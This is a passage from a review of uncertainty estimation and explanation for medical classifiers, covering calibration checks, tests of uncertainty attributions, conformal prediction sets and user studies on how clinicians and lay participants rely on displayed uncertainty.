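| Variance of explanations | An ensemble and a deterministic explainer | One explanation per network | Epistemic only |
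| Missing and conflicting evidence | Gradients and a network trained to output evidence | One attribution map per class | Divides missing from conflicting evidence instead |
| Class contributions | An ensemble | Almost nothing beyond running the ensemble | Epistemic only |

A Bayesian network or Monte Carlo dropout can replace the ensemble in most rows of the table. For a hospital that already runs an ensemble, class contributions are the obvious place to start because they take little extra computation. Shapley values suit short patient records, especially when the hospital has bought a classifier and can't inspect its gradients. Choosing a method for images is harder because the most convincing results come from digits and faces.

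Each type of answer suggests a different response. A map can help the haematologist decide whether to retake the image or ignore a blot of stain. If the doubt comes from one entry in a patient's record, a doctor can check the entry or repeat the test that produced it. If it comes from a particular class, the doctor can consider that diagnosis and look for a test that would rule it out.

But an attribution can only show where the doubt arises, not what would settle it. A test that nobody has ordered isn't in the record, so it can't be assigned a share of the uncertainty, however decisive its result might be. Depeweg and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they suggest that a feature with a strong effect on aleatoric uncertainty may interact with something unmeasured, but somebody still has to work out what that is.

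Removing the source of the doubt may not help either. In the Shapley example, ignoring the cell's size would lower the classifier's uncertainty from 0.8 bits to 0.4, but only by discarding evidence that might be correct. To choose a test, the haematologist needs to know what results it could give and how much each would change the diagnosis, and she has to supply that knowledge herself.

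## Checking the score and its explanation before an expert sees them

The haematologist can't tell from her screen whether an uncertainty score works, or whether its explanation shows the real source of the uncertainty. Developers can check both beforehand on cases with known labels. They should check the score first, because explaining it is useless if the score is meaningless.

### Calibration, ranking and a second site

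To check calibration, developers group test cases by the classifier's confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct labels. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, with each group weighted by its size. Suppose a classifier labels 100 cells. On 60 of them its average confidence is 95%, but it gets 51 right (85%). On the other 40 its average confidence is 60%, and it gets 24 right (60%). The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The first group, where the classifier is overconfident, lies below the diagonal in a plot of accuracy against confidence.

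The score should also be higher for wrong labels than for right ones. AUROC measures this with a single number. A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the classifier sends more of its most uncertain cases to an expert. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier keeps, and risk is the error rate among them.

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten cells right, and developers rank the cells from least to most uncertain. The two errors might rank fifth and tenth under a useful score, but first and second under a failed one.

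| Cells kept | Coverage | Risk with the useful score | Risk with the failed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 6 | 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 50% |

As the expert takes over more cells, the risk under the useful score falls to zero, apart from a temporary rise while the error in fifth place makes up a larger share of the remaining cells. Under the failed score, the remaining labels become less reliable. A random score would keep the risk at about 20%, so a line that stays flat or rises as coverage falls is a sign that the score has failed.

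The area under this curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. On blood cells, Wang and colleagues report an area of 0.139 for egRUE, 0.204 for an ensemble and 0.306 for entropy. On the colorectal cancer records, egRUE's area was 0.044. About 2.6% of those patients had cancer, so if the test set had the same share, a program that called everyone healthy would have an area of about 0.026 and miss every cancer. A clinic should therefore plot missed cancers separately from false alarms, as Toure and Stephens did for serious eye disease.

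The curve also depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 uncertainty methods, mostly on ImageNet photographs. Two methods that train a network to output evidence were the best at ranking errors as more uncertain than correct answers. But they also made more errors, so they lost their advantage when the test measured the accuracy of the kept predictions.

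Finally, developers need to repeat the checks on data from another site. Mucsányi and colleagues imitated a change in data by corrupting photographs enough to lower accuracy by 27%. The best detector of these images had been trained on examples with the same level of corruption, and it was no longer the best at the next level. A score tuned to one hospital's microscope could fail similarly at another hospital. Developers need to calculate the AUROC and plot the curve separately for each site, because a score could do well on pooled data merely by recognising the new site.

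### A score that was near zero for every case

In *Integrative multi-stage deep learning framework for ovarian tumor ultrasound classification*, Alsubai, Almadhor and Al Hejaili (2026) trained a network to sort ultrasound images into eight types of tumour and reported 91.9% accuracy. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the predictions under Monte Carlo dropout and plotted it separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. The variance was near zero for both, so a radiologist would have seen a low uncertainty score on almost every misclassified tumour.

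Alsubai and colleagues acknowledge beside the plot that the score gave no meaningful estimate. But elsewhere in the paper they write that misclassified images had higher uncertainty and that the score could guide radiologists to cases needing review. In their conclusion, they credit dropout with making the system more trustworthy and do not mention that the score failed.

They don't identify the cause. A developer would first check that dropout was on during the repeated passes. The plot also doesn't rule out a small possibility that the tiny variances still rank the errors correctly. Computing an AUROC would settle this.

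The network was also poorly calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.156, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 16 percentage points on average. The published breakdown of right and wrong labels covers only the four most common tumour types, although a radiologist would most want a warning about rare types. All the images came from one hospital in Beijing, so the network could not be checked on images from a second site.

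### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If a system also labels uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic, developers have to check that the labels are right. The usual decomposition separates the two poorly. Mucsányi and colleagues applied it to twelve methods and measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 when both put the cases in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet and was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods on a set of smaller photographs.

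Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data, which raises the network's epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part by comparing epistemic estimates with disagreement among human annotators, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They attribute the rest to the decomposition.

Separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can mislead an expert if the two nearly always rise together. A haematologist who reads "epistemic uncertainty: high" may rely on her own reading of the cell, even though the cell may be one that no expert could classify from the image. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse recordings, advises developers to keep this problem in mind when they use the separate estimates for diagnosis.

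The names are also a poor guide to what each estimate is good for. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones do, and that epistemic estimates predict disagreement among annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. It recommends choosing a score by its performance on the task, whatever its name, and this seems the safest course for a clinic. A system should tell the haematologist that a cell is unlike the training cells only if tests have shown that its score detects such cells.

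Mucsányi and colleagues found one pair of scores with a correlation of only 0.15: an ordinary network's own uncertainty and the distance from the training images in latent space. The distance score was unrelated to annotators' disagreement, which makes it a purer measure of unfamiliarity. But it could not separate right from wrong labels on familiar images, so a system would need to show both scores.

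Direct tests of uncertainty estimates are also becoming possible. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides 13 partly artificial datasets for which the true uncertainty can be calculated, so developers can compare each estimate with the quantity it is meant to measure.

### A generative model that supplies the truth

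An explanation is harder to check than a score, because nobody knows the true source of the model's uncertainty about a real cell. Antorán and colleagues created artificial data with known true probabilities.

1. Train a generative model on real data so that it can produce both cases and labels. This model then serves as the truth.
2. Generate artificial cases and use them to train a classifier, along with any other generator that the explanation method needs.
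3. Generate new cases, select those the classifier is unsure about, and make a counterfactual for each.
4. Use the first generative model to calculate the true class probabilities of each counterfactual.

The counterfactual has removed real ambiguity only if the true entropy falls, not just the classifier's. Epistemic uncertainty belongs to the classifier and has no true value in the generative model, so to check reductions in it, Antorán and colleagues measured how much the classifier's error fell.

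They combined the uncertainty removed and the size of the change into a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A method that leaves the case unchanged scores 0.71. The table compares CLUE, which searches a latent space, with a method that takes a single step along the gradient and one that replaces selected features with values a generator predicts.

| Data | Uncertainty | Gradient step | CLUE | Replacing features |
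|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine quality | Aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

On the digits, the gradient step was barely better than doing nothing, while CLUE clearly reduced uncertainty. On COMPAS, the gradient step did slightly better than CLUE on aleatoric uncertainty, which Antorán and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the data, since two features are enough to predict reoffending. For epistemic uncertainty on COMPAS, no method did better than leaving the case unchanged. In their results, the gradient step also beat CLUE on aleatoric uncertainty for the wine data, although they describe it as poor on every dataset except COMPAS.

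The ranking also depends on what else the developer wants from a counterfactual. When Antorán and colleagues considered the plausibility of the result instead of the size of the change, CLUE ranked first on aleatoric uncertainty in COMPAS, with 0.04 compared with 0.12 for the gradient step.

This is the most convincing of the tests, because a method can't pass it by exploiting the classifier's weaknesses. However, the generative model that supplies the truth is a type of variational autoencoder, like the one CLUE searches, which may favour CLUE. A related test on real data gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. For blood cells, the quality of the artificial cells would limit the test's reliability.

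### Removing features and retraining

A remove-and-retrain test needs no artificial data. Developers rank the features by their share of the uncertainty, remove the highest-ranked ones, retrain the model and measure its performance. They retrain because the original model was not trained on cases with missing features, and its performance could drop sharply for that reason alone.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on the colorectal cancer records. They removed the most uncertain features and retrained the model, which generally separated patients with and without cancer better when they used egRUE to pick the features than when they used RUE. They present the result only as a plot and conclude that egRUE's shares better reflect each feature's true uncertainty.

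That conclusion is too strong. A feature with no bearing on cancer could also be removed without making the predictions worse, so a method that picked only irrelevant features would do very well on this test. The test measures the quality of the predictions but not whether the uncertainty fell. A comparison with randomly chosen features and a second plot showing the uncertainty score itself would make the test more informative.

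On blood cells, Wang and colleagues used a related test without retraining. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of uncertainty and calculated the area under the accuracy curve, treating a larger area as better. egRUE scored 0.148, and versions with other attribution methods scored 0.133 to 0.144. If the horizontal axis runs from 0.1 to 0.9, an area of 0.148 means an average accuracy of about 18.5%. Platelets make up 19.5% of the original images, so calling every cell in them a platelet would have been about as accurate. If so, the classifier had practically stopped working, and the small differences between methods mean little.

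### Several measures at once

Schiller and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough, and propose eight measures of five properties. They tested the measures on wine quality and handwritten digit data, using the method that derives uncertainty shares from the variance of a network's explanations.

They also included two explainers that should fail because they rely on random sampling, which breaks the method's assumptions. These are sampled Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model to random variations of a case. A good measure should rate both worse than a deterministic explainer such as integrated gradients. The table shows seven of the measures on the wine data with Monte Carlo dropout.

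| Property | Test | Better | Integrated gradients | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Replace the top features and track the uncertainty | Lower | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Consistency | Repeat with new random seeds and compare rankings | Higher | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Consistency | Repeat with new random seeds and compare the shares' overall pattern | Higher | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
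| Continuity | Change the case slightly and measure the change in shares | Lower | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Compactness | Measure how widely the shares are spread | Lower | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Conveyance | Make one feature extreme and see whether it rises in the ranking | Higher | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Conveyance | Compare the ranking with an approximate calculation | Higher | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

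The two measures of consistency disagree sharply. Sampled Shapley values ranked the features almost randomly each time, yet the overall pattern of shares looked 96% similar. This is probably because these explainers spread the uncertainty almost evenly, and two nearly even patterns look alike whatever their order. Their compactness figures are close to 2.40, the value for a perfectly even spread across eleven features. A developer who checked only the pattern of shares would have approved an explanation that was largely noise.

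The continuity measure wrongly ranked sampled Shapley values best. Schiller and colleagues found that a few extreme cases dominated its average.

The most important measure, correctness, performed poorly. On the wine data, it barely distinguished the explainers that should fail from the others. On the digits, the correlation between explainers on which images were well explained was only 0.04, compared with 0.82 on wine. The test replaces features to remove uncertainty, but a replacement can produce a case unlike the training data, which adds new uncertainty. The blurring tests in the previous section have the same weakness, so their percentages should be read with some caution.

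Schiller and colleagues added a property called conveyance, which is whether an explanation attributes deliberately introduced uncertainty to the right feature. When they inverted the colours of small patches in the digits, every explainer ranked those patches lower on average instead of higher. Either the explanations or the test must be at fault, but we can't tell which from the results. The two kinds of conveyance measure were also almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues see them as complementary, but one of them may not measure conveyance at all.

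They recommend comparing methods by compactness, ranking consistency and agreement with the approximate calculation, because these measures rank methods similarly from case to case. But a method that highlighted the same pixel in every image would be perfectly consistent and compact. The measures can therefore rule out bad explanations, but they don't show that the remaining ones are right.

### Prediction explanations that change when the model is unsure

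Many systems show an explanation of the prediction next to the uncertainty score. These explanations tend to become unstable as epistemic uncertainty rises. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) found this in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, using data on wine, beans and rice. They sorted test cases into three equal groups by the epistemic uncertainty of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. They then drew 50 cases from each group, added slight noise to the features and compared the rankings of Shapley values before and after. At every noise level, the rankings changed most in the high-uncertainty group, while the low and medium groups differed much less from each other.

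They then tested a rule that withholds explanations for the most uncertain cases. They called an explanation stable if its ranking agreed with the original at 0.7 or higher, where 1 means identical. The table shows the effect of withholding half the explanations. The first column of results follows from their published figures.

| Data | Stable when all are shown | Stable among those shown after withholding half | Stable explanations lost |
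|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 74% | 43% |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 43% |

The rule worked well for beans and rice, but it withheld many good explanations. When it withheld 10% of the bean explanations, 89% of the rest were stable, and only 1% of the stable ones were lost. The rule was weaker for wine, where the uncertainty varied less from case to case. With a neural network and LIME, withholding half of the wine explanations slightly lowered the average agreement, from 0.747 to 0.725. The rule was also weaker on a small dataset of bacterial proteins.

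Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that explanations of uncertain predictions are also less faithful. When they took the features to which the explanation gave the largest shares and set them to typical values, confident predictions changed much more than uncertain ones. However, uncertain predictions may have had less evidence to remove, so this experiment supports their conclusion less strongly than the one on stability.

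Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, had already proposed withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high and telling the user that the model lacks training on such cases. For other cases, they proposed showing feature shares when aleatoric uncertainty is low and a counterfactual when it is high.

They tested the proposal on ten tabular datasets, several of them medical. For each case, they measured how much the Shapley values changed after small changes to the input, then correlated this instability with aleatoric uncertainty. They then removed the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty and recalculated the correlation. When they estimated uncertainty from the labels of nearby training cases, the correlation rose on eight of the ten datasets, for example from 0.21 to 0.48 on heart disease and from −0.31 to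 0.52 on wine. When they used an ensemble's estimates, it rose on four datasets and fell on five, including from 0.36 to 0.07 on breast cancer.

So the benefit depends on how the system estimates uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues rely mainly on examples to support withholding itself. In data on types of glass, the most uncertain sample was an outlier on the two features that its explanation ranked highest.

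The evidence justifies a warning beside the explanation of an uncertain prediction, and withholding the explanation is reasonable if a developer has tested the cut-off on similar cases. The problem may also affect uncertainty explanations, though neither study tested this. For instance, egRUE weights each reconstruction error by a prediction explanation, so its weights could be least stable in the cases where the haematologist needs them most.

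### Faithful explanations that don't help

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still be useless. A map may correctly show that the network's uncertainty comes from the edge of a cell, but a haematologist can't act on this if she can't relate the edge to any diagnosis. She may also mistake the marked region for a sign of disease.

Antorán and colleagues showed graduate students in machine learning one case where the classifier's prediction was uncertain and a comparison case where it was certain. The students then predicted whether the classifier's prediction for a third case would be certain. Ten students took each version of the survey, which used COMPAS and data on law school students. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE supplied the comparison case, 62% when the researchers picked it at random and 53% when a gradient step produced it.

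The test with known truth gave little indication that people would do worse with the gradient step than with a comparison case chosen at random. For aleatoric uncertainty, the gradient step and CLUE had scored almost the same on both datasets, at 0.13 and 0.18 on COMPAS and 0.67 and 0.64 on the law school data. The students also only had to predict the classifier's uncertainty, and a haematologist could learn to do that perfectly and still accept the wrong label for a cell.

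## Presenting uncertainty and its explanation to people

Suppose a dermatologist is deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion. On an agreed scale, a missed cancer has a loss of 20, an unneeded biopsy has a loss of 1, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. If the probability of cancer is p, leaving the lesion alone has an expected loss of 20p, and a biopsy has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Above that, she should do the biopsy.

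For her first patient, every network in a calibrated ensemble gives a 30% probability of cancer. The entropy is 0.88 bits out of a possible 1, so the system would flag the lesion as very uncertain. But a biopsy is clearly the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.7 compared with 6 for leaving the lesion alone. It would also be the clear choice at 10% or 50%.

For her second patient, half the networks give 2% and half give 30%. At the average of 16%, a biopsy is the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.84. But if she could find out which half was right, she would leave the lesion alone at 2% (an expected loss of 0.4) and biopsy it at 30% (0.7), for an average of 0.55.

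| Networks' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Expected cost now | Expected cost if she knew which networks were right | Most she could save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Half 2%, half 30% | 0.63 bits | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

An explanation is worth a clinician's time if the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of the threshold, the explanation helps her tell which are right, and the expected benefit outweighs the time spent reading it. Entropy ranks these two lesions in the wrong order for this purpose. An explanation could still be useful for the first lesion if it pointed to a cheap test that might bring the probability below the 4.8% threshold. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both were equally bad, it would be 50%, and neither lesion would need a biopsy or an explanation.

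### When to show the prediction and its uncertainty

The same reasoning applies to the prediction itself, which can make an expert's decisions worse. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing a piece of information as

value = expected cost of people's decisions without it − expected cost with it

They prove that a system should show the information only where this value is positive. If it can show it in only a limited share of cases, it should choose those with the highest values.

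Suppose haematologists working alone mislabel 30% of common cells and 5% of a rare type. When they see the classifier's label, they mislabel 20% of the common cells and 15% of the rare ones, because the classifier often gets the rare type wrong. Showing the label therefore has a value of +0.10 for a common cell and −0.10 for a rare one. The cell's type is uncertain, so the system weights the two values by the probability of each type. If a cell has a 70% chance of being the rare type, the expected value is 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.10 = −0.04, and the system should withhold the label. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a clinic could set its own weights.

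To estimate these values, developers need cases that some people have judged with the information and others without it. If the estimates are poor, the rule can do worse than never showing anything, though Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. In their two user studies, teams did about as well or better when the rule, rather than the person, chose the cases. People seemed to follow the advice less when the system showed it unprompted than when they had asked for it, which may have reduced the benefit.

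If the system does show its prediction, also showing how uncertain the case is can help. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $80,000. The model was right on 80% of the 40 profiles.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 78.0% |
| Model's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
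| Prediction and the model's confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than unaided people, by one or two profiles in 40. The researchers recruited the unaided group separately, which weakens that comparison a little. Still, people who saw the model's confidence did slightly better than either the model or unaided people, so they must have used some judgement about when to follow the model.

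Behzad and colleagues chose the model's eight errors so that its confidence was appropriately low on four and misleadingly high on four. People who saw case-level information followed fewer of the low-confidence errors than people who saw only the prediction, but more of the high-confidence ones. The same display could therefore do more harm than good if a classifier is overconfident on most of its errors.

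### Numbers, frequencies and words

A system can give a probability as "30%" or as "30 of 100 lesions like this one". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and co-workers in which the frequency format helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately and made them less prone to favour evidence for what they already believed. The quality of the joint decisions also varied with people's age and familiarity with statistics. A frequency has to be calibrated just as a percentage does, and "like this one" needs a definition that the expert would accept.

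People can also misunderstand what a number means. Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, define confidence between two classes as the difference between their probabilities. In one of their examples, the model has 43.6% confidence that a person earns less than $50,000. This corresponds to a 72% probability that the prediction is right, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the prediction is probably wrong. The probability of the predicted class is easier to interpret, and people can compare it with a decision threshold.

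Small differences in wording can also affect how much people rely on a model. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an earlier finding that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers began with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." reduced this reliance less. Verbal warnings are quick to read, but the dermatologist couldn't tell from "I'm not sure" whether the probability was above 4.8%.

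Whether numbers help more than explanations may depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions from a law school admission test. A language model had answered six of the questions correctly. Each of the four groups of 20 people saw the model's answers in a different form.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Found the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
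|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People caught somewhat more of the wrong answers when they saw probabilities, but they also rejected more of the right ones, so their accuracy did not improve. When they saw the language model's explanations, they caught more of the wrong answers and rejected fewer of the right ones, perhaps because a reader can check a written argument step by step.

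The pattern was different for visual puzzles, in which 100 people tried to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Accuracy was 24.6% without help and 53.5% to 60.5% with it. It was highest with probabilities, but none of the four kinds of help was significantly better than another. On puzzles the model got wrong, people found the right answer 16.2% of the time with the language model's explanations and 37.5% of the time with probabilities, although this difference could be due to chance. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, so the format was not the only difference between them.

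These explanations were of answers, not uncertainty, so they are only indirectly relevant to a map of doubtful pixels. Such a map is probably closer to the visual puzzles, because it gives the haematologist no argument to check.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy would have been on the same responses under a rule that accepted the model's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have stopped people from overruling right answers, but it would also have discarded some of their corrections, reducing the share of the model's errors that people corrected from 37.5% to 31.2%. A clinic might not accept that reduction in exchange for higher overall accuracy if it meant missing more cancers.

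### Sets of possible classes

A system can list every class that remains plausible instead of giving one label with a number. The haematologist would see "immature granulocyte or mature neutrophil" for a doubtful cell and a single name for a clear one. Conformal prediction builds such sets so that they contain the true class in a chosen share of cases, called the coverage.

1. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 20%.
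2. Take n labelled cases that the classifier was not trained on. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.
3. Sort these values and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new case, list every class for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose nine labelled cells have the values 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth value, 0.70, and the system lists every class with a probability of at least 0.30. It lists one class for a cell with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and two for a cell with 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07. It lists none for a cell with four classes at 0.25 each. That empty list would puzzle a haematologist who had learned that longer lists mean more doubt. Developers often use more refined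 versions of this method.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested the sets in a preregistered randomized trial with members of the public. Participants named objects in photographs taken from odd angles, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified the names of people and things in sentences. One group had no help, one always saw the model's top three classes, and one saw conformal sets. The researchers matched the two kinds of set to contain the right answer about equally often.

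In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three classes, but they were not consistently faster than people without help. Cresswell and colleagues conclude that people used the uncertainty conveyed by set size. But the conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 classes instead of three, and a shorter list leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. The trial can't fully separate these two effects.

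The benefit might be different for specialists. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One always recognises the right class if it is in the set, and the other picks from the set at random. With sets of four classes and 95% coverage, the first would be right 95% of the time and the second about 24%. A short list therefore matters a lot to someone who is guessing, but a haematologist who can recognise the cell might prefer a longer list that is less likely to omit the right type. If nobody can classify the cell from the image, though, the haematologist is guessing too, so a short list matters to her as well.

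Sets also work poorly when one kind of error is much worse than the other. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) compares them with calibrated probabilities and argues that the best way for a decision maker to use a set is not well defined. In the biopsy example, a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" doesn't give the dermatologist a probability to compare with 4.8%. A set containing only "benign" is more dangerous, because under the threshold calculated above, the system would leave out "malignant" at a probability of 10%, even though she should take the biopsy. Developers could set a stricter error rate for malignant lesions, but she would still need the probability to weigh the harm of a missed cancer against that of an unnecessary biopsy.

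Finally, the coverage is an average, and it holds only if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. If sets contain the true class for 95% of common cells and 62% of rare ones, and 15% of cells are rare, the overall coverage is still 90%. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that classify sketches. The target was 90%, but the largest sets, with more than 100 classes, contained the true class only 59% to 85% of the time. These figures are rough because few sketches had sets this large. Still, a user who saw "90% coverage" beside such a set would trust it too much when the model was least certain.

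### Comparison cases, graphs and maps

Researchers have tested several ways to present explanations of uncertainty, mostly by asking people questions about the model. In the survey by Antorán and colleagues described in the previous section, students used one case the classifier was uncertain about and one it was certain about to predict whether it would be certain about a third.

In one question, the uncertain case was a man with one prior conviction who had reoffended before. The certain case was a man of another race with no prior conviction and no earlier reoffence. The third man, of a third race, also had neither, so a student who thought his record mattered more than his race would answer "certain".

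The survey also had a version in which people had chosen the certain case. With ten students answering 18 questions, each version produced 180 answers.

| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 148 of 180 (82%) |
| Chosen by a person | 112 of 180 (62%) |
| Chosen at random | 111 of 180 (62%) |
| Gradient step | 95 of 180 (53%) |

Examples chosen by people led to only one more correct answer than examples chosen at random. Antorán and colleagues suggest that CLUE did better because it can generate a suitable comparison, while people had to choose from existing cases. The gradient step did worse than random selection, so a bad explanation can be worse than an unrelated example. The statistical tests treated answers from the same student as independent, but CLUE's lead is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

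The students predicted the classifier's uncertainty, not whether anyone would reoffend. Antorán and colleagues used one pair per question because the students, who knew little about criminal justice or college admissions, had trouble following more than one.

Le and colleagues asked 180 crowd workers a similar question. The workers saw three people and had to pick the one for whom the model would be most confident in its prediction. The model predicted income in one experiment and whether employees would leave a company in the other. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and "not enough information" scored zero. One group had no explanation. Another had a table of counterfactuals, which showed, for example, that confidence in a prediction of low income would fall from 91.5% to 43.6% if a divorced or widowed person were married. A third had a graph of the model's confidence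 for each value of one feature.

Both explanations helped people predict the model's confidence, and the graph was no better than the table. This was a fairly easy test to pass, because the control group had almost no information to base a prediction on. In the income task, people liked and trusted the graph more than the table, although they understood the model about equally well with either.

People also trusted the model more with either explanation than with none. The experiments gave no evidence that the model deserved more trust, and an explanation of low confidence should arguably make people more cautious. Le and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations improved people's decisions, which they list as future work.

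In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), 100 of the 196 participants saw maps of a whole dataset along with accuracy figures, and the other 96 saw only the figures. Each dot on a map represented a handwritten digit, and its colour showed whether the model was certain. Example digits appeared at the side.

People who compared the maps of two equally accurate models trusted the less uncertain one more. Newen and colleagues interpret this as trust calibration, meaning that people's trust matched how much each model deserved. But the trusted model had fewer uncertain digits and was also better at flagging the badly written ones, and only the second is a good reason for trust. When asked what had decided their choice, 36 people named the number of uncertain digits and 29 named whether the labels made sense. The 36 would presumably also have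 trusted a model that was never uncertain, like the tumour classifier whose uncertainty score was near zero for every image.

Satisfaction and trust in the explanation did not differ significantly between people who saw the maps and people who saw only figures. The shaded background, which showed the estimated uncertainty of digits that weren't in the data, confused some participants. Newen and colleagues recommend fewer colours and clearer distinctions. They did not measure decisions about individual digits.

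People can also explore a latent space themselves. In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) let 16 computer scientists compare two maps of digits or clothing. One was a fixed plot of real images. The other used a variational autoencoder to generate an image for any point, so users could move from one class to another and watch the classifier's label and confidence change.

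With the interactive map, participants were better at describing how to change an image to get a different label. Their average score rose from 63% to 90%, though the study was too small to measure the gain reliably. They were about equally satisfied with the two maps.

Participants ranked three regions by how far they would trust the classifier in each: one with a single class, one with a mixture of classes, and one with no real images. With the interactive map, nine of the 16 wrongly raised the empty region in their ranking, five of them above the mixed region and four above the single-class region. The generated images looked clear and the classifier was confident about them, so the empty region seemed reliable even though the classifier had no data there.

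In the mixed region, the classifier's uncertainty was visible and justified. A haematologist who made the same mistake would trust the classifier most on cells unlike any in its training data. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend marking generated images clearly and showing how far each one is from the nearest real image. They measured how well participants understood the classifier and where they trusted it, but did not test whether participants labelled images more accurately.

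None of these four studies shows that explaining a model's uncertainty improves decisions. In the experiments that measured decisions, such as those on income and on prediction sets, participants mostly saw how uncertain the model was but not why.

### Whole answers, reasoning steps and single words

Villavicencio and colleagues came closer to testing both at once by showing people which part of an answer was in doubt. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer written by a language model. Four answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and a second saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the text with doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

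| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Opened a link | Searched the web | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No clear change | No clear change | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | No clear change | No clear change | 65% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, even though the shading showed the model's uncertainty. The diagram made people check less, even though it lowered their confidence in their own answers. One participant who saw it said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarized the key information. People may have treated a detailed account of the model's uncertainty as a substitute for checking the facts.

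The three displays differed in how finely they divided the answer, where their scores came from, and their visual design. The word scores came from the model's word probabilities, and the others came from asking the model how sure it was. So the experiment compares three realistic displays, and we can't attribute differences in their results to the level of detail alone.

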